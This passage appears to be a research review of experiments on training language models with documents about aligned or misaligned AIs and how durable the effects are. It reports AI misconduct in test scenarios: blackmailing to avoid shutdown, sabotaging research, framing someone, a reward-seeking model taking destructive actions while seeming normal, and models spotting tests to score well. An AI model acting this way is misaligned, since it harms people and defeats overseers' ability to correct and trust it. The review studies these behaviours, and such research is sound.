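The chat results are hard to explain if a model simply imitates the AIs it has read about, because documents about AIs that deceive and sabotage did not make its behaviour worse. OpenAI suggests instead that both kinds of document make alignment more salient, so that the model recognises what is at stake and learns good behaviour from fewer examples in reinforcement learning.

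This explanation fits Tice and colleagues' model with misalignment documents throughout training, which ended up better than the baseline. It doesn't account for their two late versions, which remained worse than the baseline even after post-training that included safety examples.

The proposed mechanism also has a gap. Greater awareness of alignment might help a model learn from rewards for honesty or restraint, but it is less clear how it would help in OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to maths, coding and reasoning problems and included no safety training. Alignment scores still rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, including for the model that had seen no documents. Learning to reason before answering may have helped all three models work out what each test required.

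The third model is also an imperfect comparison because it skipped the document stage, so any effect of training on 340 million extra tokens would look like an effect of salience. A fourth copy trained on documents about an unrelated subject would control for this, and a fifth trained on neutral discussions of AI safety would test salience more directly. OpenAI also warns that the documents might make a model better at recognising a test, which could raise its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

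The documents might have had a larger effect with a different design. OpenAI lists more tokens, other kinds of text and earlier insertion as possible improvements. Its negative result applies to only one collection of fictional scenarios, which Tice and colleagues built to resemble their own questions.

### Anthropic's documents about principles

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a different kind of text. The researchers work at Anthropic, which has written a constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of the character and values it wants them to have. They generated fictional stories about AIs that live up to this constitution, along with documents discussing it. They trained a base model on this material, then on a small, general set of chat transcripts.

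The main test puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails show that someone plans to shut the model down and that this person is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. After training on a large collection of constitutional documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the training material was not about blackmail or similar dilemmas.

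Training on a small collection of stories, 14 million tokens in total, also significantly lowered the rate of misconduct across the team's scenarios. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the constitutional documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Many of these stories depicted ordinary but difficult conversations and narrated how the AI character set boundaries or handled criticism. The team isn't sure whether those details matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would be enough.

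To test persistence, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, from the smallest line of Claude models:

1. The baseline received only supervised fine-tuning on general chat and agentic data.
2. The second trained on constitutional documents first, then on the same general data.
3. The third trained on the documents, then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
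4. The fourth trained on the documents, then on conversations about its values and beliefs.

All four models then went through reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmlessness. The advantage from the documents remained, and Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved the models further. The baseline and the second version are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the documents.

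This is good evidence that the documents can still add something after later safety training, but weaker evidence that their effect would survive training with other aims. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of behaviour the documents encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded success at maths, coding and reasoning. Both results could hold if an effect lasts when later training supports it, but fades on unfamiliar questions when later training doesn't.

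The documents also differ. Tice and colleagues' documents describe various AIs making particular choices, while Anthropic's describe the model's own intended character at length and explain the reasons for it. A model that learns why Claude should accept being shut down might apply that reason to a new situation more easily than one that has read about other AIs accepting it. Kutasov and colleagues didn't train on the documents OpenAI used, so they haven't tested whether this difference caused the better result.

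Anthropic also had no version trained on stories about badly behaved AIs. OpenAI's comparison with misalignment documents showed that the content of the documents often mattered little, so without a similar control, Anthropic can't rule out that some of its improvement also came from salience. The two studies agree better on blackmail than their overall conclusions suggest. OpenAI used a lightly adapted version of the same scenario, and its alignment documents improved the score there more than its misalignment documents did.

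Like OpenAI, Anthropic added the documents after pretraining, in a separate stage starting from a base model. Neither experiment tested an annealing phase.

#### When the pretraining prior matters

Kutasov and colleagues argue that documents should still matter in a post-trained model because the model reverts to its pretraining prior in situations its safety training did not cover. This prior is what the model learned from ordinary text about how an AI would act. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so in an agentic scenario the model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story.

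In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Safety training seems to have changed how the model behaves as Claude more than it changed the model's broader expectations about AIs.

However, OpenAI's experiment does not fit this explanation well. On average, the alignment documents made almost no difference in agentic tests. The model had no safety training, so its pretraining prior should have had unusually strong influence, and the documents should have had a clear effect. Perhaps the documents failed to change the relevant part of the prior, or reinforcement learning on hard problems changed agentic behaviour by itself.

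Anthropic's chat experiments suggest that documents may not be the most efficient way to change the final model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

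A few million tokens of suitable conversation in post-training can have a very large effect. One collection contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on it matched the best result from 85 million tokens of transcripts that imitated the test, which was about 1%. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on the imitations. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the document experiments, which used different scenarios and starting models.

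Documents may be better for teaching what the constitution says. When the team converted documents into chats with the same information, models trained on the documents recalled it better and made up less than models trained on the chats. But the document-trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so the information had not fully become part of how the assistant describes itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents, good chat examples and varied reinforcement learning each had some benefit beyond the others.

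### Whether early exposure lasts longer

The idea that models might learn values better from the start of training predates the work on alignment documents. According to Sam and colleagues, Tomasz Korbak and others found in 2023 that building human preferences into pretraining led models with about 100 million parameters to produce less toxic text than fine-tuning did. Their study did not compare early with late pretraining.

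Tice and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison. Because the version with documents throughout training also received the mid-training version's late dose, the difference between the two estimates what the early documents added. These are the misalignment rates on the article questions, again with the "AI assistant" prompt after post-training:

| Corpus and stage of the model | Late documents only | Early and late documents |
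|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, base model | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary, post-trained | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Filtered, base model | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Filtered, post-trained | 17.5% | 10.6% |

In the base models, the early documents appeared useless or slightly harmful, but after post-training, the models that had seen them did about 7 or 8 points better. A team that tested only base models would therefore have concluded that it could safely drop the early documents. The pattern appeared on both corpora, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

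Repetition could also explain why the effect lasted longer in the models with early documents, since they saw 11 times as many documents in total. Early documents may help the effect last, but they don't seem to be necessary, because continued pretraining without them produced nearly the same final rates as insertion throughout. Its 500 million tokens were much more concentrated than in mid-training and came immediately before post-training.

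Synthetic Persona Pretraining found that late persona documents helped mainly after early exposure. This is consistent with the comparison between inserting documents throughout pretraining and inserting them in mid-training.

Sam and colleagues tested durability more directly. Their models had started training on safety data at different points in pretraining. The researchers gave these models instruction tuning that included safety examples, then trained them for one pass on GSM8K's maths problems. The problems are unrelated to safety, but training on them can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

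Under ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the data was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After the maths training, starting at about 20% was best, so the 60% start seems to have lost some of its advantage. With the decoding method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful text, introducing the data from the beginning of pretraining was best both before and after the maths training.

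Sam and colleagues got a different result with an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request so that the model complies. With the same safety-focused decoding, models that first saw the safety data after 20% or 60% of training resisted this attack significantly better than models that saw it from the start. Under ordinary sampling, timing made little difference.

Sam and colleagues tentatively explain the advantage of waiting to introduce safety data. At the very beginning, safety data may compete with learning basic language and leave the model with shallow rules, whereas a model that has already learned about the subject can connect the safety data to it. They also suggest that safety-focused decoding benefits from an early start because the model has longer to learn which text should get a warning marker.

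The team acknowledges that the amount of safety data varied along with its timing, but argues that timing must also matter because more data did not consistently make the models safer. That result could also mean that an intermediate amount works best. Even with the latest start, the safety data covered 40% of pretraining, so none of the runs resembles a small dose in an annealing phase.

For capabilities, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) makes a strong case for mixing specialised data into pretraining instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. The team at DatologyAI, a data-curation company, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Between 0% and 5% of those tokens came from a specialised collection, which contained about 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, a model saw the collection about 33 times. The team then fine-tuned each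 model on the same collection until its loss on held-out text from that field began to rise.

Models with early exposure finished with a lower loss in all three fields: 2.0% lower for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. On music, they matched the best ordinary model with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. They also forgot less general text during fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* attributes this to a model needing to change less when it is already familiar with the field. During pretraining, the surrounding web text also keeps the model from memorising the specialised documents, even after dozens of passes.

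This explanation could apply to post-training for safety. A base model that already predicts good behaviour from AI assistants might need smaller changes to become a well-behaved assistant, and might lose less of what it knows. But the DatologyAI experiment measured only how well models kept general knowledge while learning more of the specialised subject. It therefore doesn't show how much models would keep of the specialised subject, or of alignment documents, when later trained on something else.

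Even for capabilities, starting early is not always best, since the team found that a small collection of specialised data worked better when introduced later in pretraining. A shortage of documents is less of a problem for alignment because developers can generate more, but thousands of variations on the same few scenarios may have the same effect as repeating a small collection many times.

Tice and colleagues' base-model comparison lacks a model that saw the documents only early in pretraining. Such a run would be even more useful if it included post-training. Researchers could add the same 500 million tokens, at the same concentration, to an early part of pretraining in one model, mid-training in another and continued pretraining in a third. Judging by the team's earlier runs, post-training each version would add fewer than 200 GPU-hours. If the early model had a higher misalignment rate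 than the others before post-training but a lower one afterwards, the effect of early documents would be more durable. If its rate was close to the baseline's at both points, the benefit of including documents throughout training would more likely come from their number or from the combination of early and late exposure.

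## How little contrary training undoes the effect

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a model learned a preference from 190 million tokens of documents, and 164 short examples that contradicted those documents overturned it. By contrast, Tice and colleagues found that harmless, unrelated further training barely changed the misalignment rates of their post-trained models.

### A task with two possible motives

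The main experiments in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* use a task called Dispatch, set in an invented world of sea trade. Each prompt lists trading runs and the crews bidding for them, with every crew's skills, work record and prices. The model replies with the crew it assigns to each run. It can choose in either of two ways:

- **Following the rules.** A fictional charter admits only crews with enough skill, any required specialty and fewer than three runs that week. Among these, it favours the crew with the fewest runs that year, and three tie-breaks settle the rest. Cost plays no part.
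- **Seeking profit.** The model picks the cheapest crew.

The team trained each model in three stages:

1. They trained a base model on synthetic manuals, memos, incident reports and similar texts about AI dispatchers who act on one of the two motives. They mixed in an equal amount of Ai2's Dolmino text. Control models saw only Dolmino.
2. They trained the model on 100 million tokens of ordinary conversations to turn it into an assistant.
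3. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of the dispatch task, going through them twice.

In the basic version of the last stage, the crew chosen under the charter is also the cheapest in every example. The examples therefore teach the task without showing whether the motive is to follow the charter or to save money. The team then tested the models on cases where these two motives lead to different crews.

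The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters). After this ambiguous fine-tuning, the version trained on the charter documents followed the rules in 90% of test cases, and the version trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The control followed the rules in 37% of cases and chose the cheapest crew in 55%. The documents alone had not produced such a strong preference. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on the charter documents chose the charter's crew only 33% of the time, and about a quarter of its answers were not in a usable format.

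### Changing 2% of the examples

The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The rate at which the rule-trained model followed the rules fell from 90% to 13%. In the reverse experiment, the profit-trained model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

The paper gives several figures for the size of the contrary data. One passage puts it at 45,000 tokens and another at 80,000, which makes the ratio of document tokens to contrary tokens

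$$\frac{190\text{ million}}{45{,}000}\approx4{,}200\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{190\text{ million}}{80{,}000}\approx2{,}400$$

An appendix mentions 180,000 tokens, which would make the ratio about 1,100. The examples are 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them should contain between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, and the lowest figure looks slightly too small. The 190 million tokens are 47.5 million distinct tokens that the model read four times. However, the fine-tuning loss counted only the answers, which make up about 2% of each example. If the examples contain 80,000 tokens, the model learned from roughly 1,600 tokens of contrary answers.

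These ratios don't isolate the effect of when data appears in training, because the documents and the examples also differ in content and format. They also don't account for how the same examples affect a model not trained on the documents. The table includes the control models and gives the percentage of test cases in which each model made the choice the documents encouraged. The 12B models trained on 50 million tokens of documents and the others on 190 million.

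| Model and documents | Ambiguous examples only | Control | With 2% contrary examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, rules | 65 | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, rules | 75 | 43 | 5 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, rules | 90 | 37 | 13 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, profit | 81 | 69 | 26 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 27B, profit | 84 | 47 | 17 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, profit | 92 | 55 | 46 | 9 |

For the rule-trained models, the contrary examples removed nearly all of the documents' effect. GLM-4.5-Air's lead over its control shrank from 53 points to 8, the 12B Gemma model's lead shrank from 43 points to 1, and the 27B model ended up below its control.

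In the last row, however, the contrary examples lowered the scores of the profit-trained GLM model and the control by 46 points each, so the documents made as much difference as before. This model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew, by 46% to 38%, although the paper describes the preference as reversed in both directions. An appendix acknowledges this exception.

Adding more charter documents helped only slightly. The GLM model trained on 1 billion tokens of them followed the rules 17% of the time after the contrary examples, compared with 13% for the one trained on 190 million.

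#### Why so few examples are enough

The 164 examples were the only ones in the fine-tuning set that distinguished the two motives. Profit explained all 8,192 answers and the rules explained 98% of them. Treat the documents as setting a model's initial odds between the motives, and suppose each contrary example favours profit by a factor $r$. Then

$$\text{final odds}=\text{initial odds}\times r^{164}$$

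Ambiguous examples have a factor of 1, so they don't change the odds. The GLM model's answers after ambiguous fine-tuning suggest initial odds of about 13 to 1 for the rules. Even if $r$ were only 1.1, the contrary examples would multiply the odds of profit by about 6 million. A neural network doesn't perform this calculation, but it shows why the effect of 2% contrary examples is less surprising than it sounds, since the other 98% gave the rules no support.

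In another version, 10% of the examples favoured the rules, 10% favoured profit and 80% were ambiguous. Overall, the examples favoured neither motive, yet this mix also removed most of the documents' effect. Perhaps the model learned to follow each motive some of the time.

A real developer's fine-tuning data would mostly support the intended behaviour, and the team tested this case in one experiment. They reproduced Model Spec Midtraining, a method from Chloe Li and others that trains a model on documents about the specification it should follow, and then on examples of following it. The team replaced 2% of those examples with ones that broke the specification. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the rate of misconduct on a test of agentic misalignment rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it rose from 44% to 65%. These increases were serious, but the documents still reduced misconduct by 34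 points, compared with 38 when no examples were contrary. With 20% contrary examples, the model trained on documents reached 67%, about the same as a model trained on neither the documents nor the specification examples. A second model, Qwen3-32B, didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the examples were contrary.

### Losing the effect without any contrary examples

Developers hope that documents will cover situations their fine-tuning examples miss. To test this, the team fine-tuned models only on examples that follow the charter but never depend on two of its seven rules, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breaks. All the models, including the controls, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents added nothing there. On the two missing rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%.

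Even this modest transfer partly depended on worked examples in the documents. About half of the documents work through a particular case, and the rest only describe the rules and their purpose. When the team replaced the worked examples for the two missing rules with the same amount of description, the benefit shrank in both models. The paper reports the drop in uplift as "by a factor of" 0.73 and 0.35, which could mean either the share lost or the share left.

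In a test with Gemma 3 12B that is easier to interpret, documents with worked cases raised rule-following from 22% to 65% with ambiguous fine-tuning, while documents without worked cases raised it only to 37%. About two thirds of the benefit therefore depended on examples of the behaviour. Tice and colleagues' documents also describe particular AIs making particular choices, so their results are little evidence of how well a statement of principles would work.

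#### Python 4

In another setting, the team invented a programming language called Python 4. Every line ends in two semicolons, list indexes start at one, and functions can't return values. The documents covered eight rules that the team later tested, but the fine-tuning examples used only four of them. An interpreter checked that the example programs ran without errors or warnings.

The table gives the percentage of test problems in which models used the four missing rules. The 12B model was trained on 22 million tokens of documents, the 31B model on 56 million, and GLM on 200 million.

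| Model | Before task fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 47.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.6 | 59.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.6 | 67.8 | 49.6 |

Over the same period, use of the four demonstrated rules rose to between 83% and 91%. The examples solved problems without the missing rules, and this may have taught the models to do the same, although no example contradicted those rules. The models also got better at problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules, but nearly always by avoiding them, such as by multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the new operator.

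This loss differs from the kind caused by contrary examples, and it may be harder for a developer to notice. The Python 4 examples came from the same subject as the documents, unlike the harmless extra training that Tice and colleagues used.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, although the reward never favoured one motive over the other. The team trained a Gemma 4 base model on charter documents, added the resulting weight changes to Google's finished assistant, and then trained copies of it on ambiguous dispatch cases. According to the paper's main text, the documents raised rule-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning (the full table of results implies 20), but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. All the models trained that way ended up preferring profit by a small majority.

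When the model could reason before answering, the documents gave it a moderate advantage from the start, which 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced slightly. In its reasoning, the model often applied the charter's terms to narrow the choice, sometimes using phrases it had seen only in the documents, before settling on the cheapest crew. The team can't tell whether the model forgot some rules or ignored them.

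The Python 4 results under reinforcement learning were less discouraging. Use of the missing rules rose from a very low level to about 20%, and use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

### Knowing the rules without following them

Models trained on contrary examples could still describe the charter. The team compared two rule-trained GLM models, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples and the other on a set in which 2% of examples favoured profit. On the dispatch task, the first followed the rules 90% of the time and the second 13%. But they scored about the same on a multiple-choice quiz about the charter, listed its criteria equally well when asked how they would pick a crew, and expressed the same preference for rules over profit. Both sometimes applied the fictional rules to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses.

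A developer who checked only what these models know and say they value would therefore miss the change. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* compares these models with a version of Claude Opus that Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to get rewards but looked normal in chat tests.

On average, the charter's crew costs about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. The team varied this gap. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the rule-trained model followed the charter at much the same rate whatever the price. After fine-tuning with the 2% of profit examples, it followed the charter much less often as the charter's crew became more expensive.

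In tests with the 27B model, rule-following clearly increased only when the prompt included the full set of rules. Reminding the model of the charter by name didn't help. Training seems to have separate effects on whether a model recalls a rule in conversation and whether it uses that rule to make decisions, and the contrary examples changed only the decisions.

### When a narrow fault spreads

Contrary training can also affect behaviour far outside its own subject. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on narrowly unsafe data, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in general, which they called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested whether alignment documents could protect their own models against this by giving them a strong expectation that AI assistants behave well, and found no protection.

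O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with documents that describe a "quarantine" mode instead of an AI that always behaves well. In this mode, marked by a newly invented token, AIs may behave badly for the sake of research. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of such documents, mixed with an equal amount of replay data. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. The system prompt put the model in quarantine mode during this fine-tuning, but the test prompts left the mode out.

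The version trained on a mixture of unsafe behaviours misbehaved in 17% of tests outside the subject of the bad advice, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. The model with documents still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. So documents can limit how far the effects of later bad training spread, at least when the developer marks that training in advance. The developer can mark the whole dataset without finding the individual bad examples.

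The method worked less reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in the fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. It was also no better than inoculation prompting, which needs no documents. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, and removes this prompt afterwards.

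### Elasticity and recency

Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity seems to imply the opposite. Their paper *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) treats training as a form of data compression and argues that a model disturbed by further training keeps more of what it learned from large datasets than from small ones. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment, so the model should drift back towards its pretrained behaviour. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the theory predicts that models will resist alignment training at first and that more thoroughly aligned models will revert faster.

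Tice and colleagues cite the elasticity theory as a reason to shape behaviour in pretraining, where it should last. But if a dataset's size protects its effect from later training, a small set of late documents gets little protection. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, 190 million tokens of documents are about one part in 53,000. Elasticity therefore gives more support to including many alignment documents throughout pretraining than to adding a few near the end.

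The theory also only partly fits the Dispatch results. GLM's control model leaned towards profit, so the theory could explain why examples favouring profit easily undid the effect of the charter documents, while examples favouring the rules left the profit documents' advantage intact. But the 12B control leaned towards profit even more strongly, and there 2% of rule-favouring examples cut the profit-trained model's score from 81% to 26%. The theory doesn't explain this drop, because a model returning to its old tendencies would not have moved away from profit. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory depends on an assumption about how text is distributed, and that they couldn't test it across all of pretraining and alignment.

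Another hypothesis is that a model's choices depend mainly on the most recent relevant training. Late documents would then have a large effect on the base model because little relevant text follows them. A few contrary fine-tuning examples on the same subject would counteract that effect because they come later still. This would fit with the effect of Tice and colleagues' documents surviving unrelated training, but no experiment has yet isolated recency as the cause.

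In the last stage, the team used LoRA, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The documents' changes to the existing weights therefore remained, which may be why the models could still recite the charter. The additional weights changed what the models did with that knowledge. So if recency does matter here, it isn't because the optimizer's moving average gradually erased the documents' effect on the weights.

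The contrary examples may outweigh the documents because they resemble the test, rather than because they come later in training. Like the test, they consist of a list of crews followed by a short answer, whereas the documents are mostly prose about dispatchers. Training a model on the 164 contrary examples first, then on the documents, and finally on the ambiguous examples would help separate the two explanations. The documents should then have the stronger effect if recency matters more, while the contrary examples should still have a strong effect if similarity does. A version that takes less compute would keep the same fine-tuning set but put all the contrary examples either at its beginning or at its end.

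### How far the results carry over

The team chose Dispatch partly because it is an artificial task set in a fictional world, so the models had no existing dispositions toward its charter. But this may also make the charter's effect unusually easy to undo. Pretraining data contains many arguments for honesty, which could reinforce documents about an honest AI, whereas nothing in it supports a rule about crews' weekly limits. The Model Spec Midtraining experiment used more realistic behaviour, and the documents' advantage persisted there when 2% of the examples were contrary.

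Most of the results also come from a single training run per condition. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, including the 11-point gain on missing rules in the 27B model. It could hardly explain a fall of 77 points, especially when the same pattern appears in three models and with several amounts of documents. The exception is Gemma 3 4B, on which documents had no effect in any amount.

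The comparison with frontier models is the most uncertain. The instruction stage used about a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3's full post-training and included no preference training. The team expects leading developers to have better methods than the published ones it followed. Anthropic's constitutional documents, for example, kept their advantage through reinforcement learning that rewarded similar behaviour. The Dispatch results give developers a reason to check their fine-tuning data for examples that conflict with their documents, but they can't establish that 2% would be enough to undo the documents' effect in a frontier model.

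The team also didn't test documents inserted during an original annealing phase. They started from finished Gemma and GLM base models and raised the learning rate again, so the document stage was continued pretraining. Documents added during the original decay might be more durable or less. In Tice and colleagues' models, the mid-training version lost more of its advantage in post-training than the continued-pretraining version did, which gives no reason to expect greater durability.

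Researchers could compare two copies of the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoint from before its final phase. One would train on the charter documents during the original anneal and the other after it, and both would then train on the same 2% of contrary examples. A 7B model may be too small to respond, however, since the 4B Gemma model never did.
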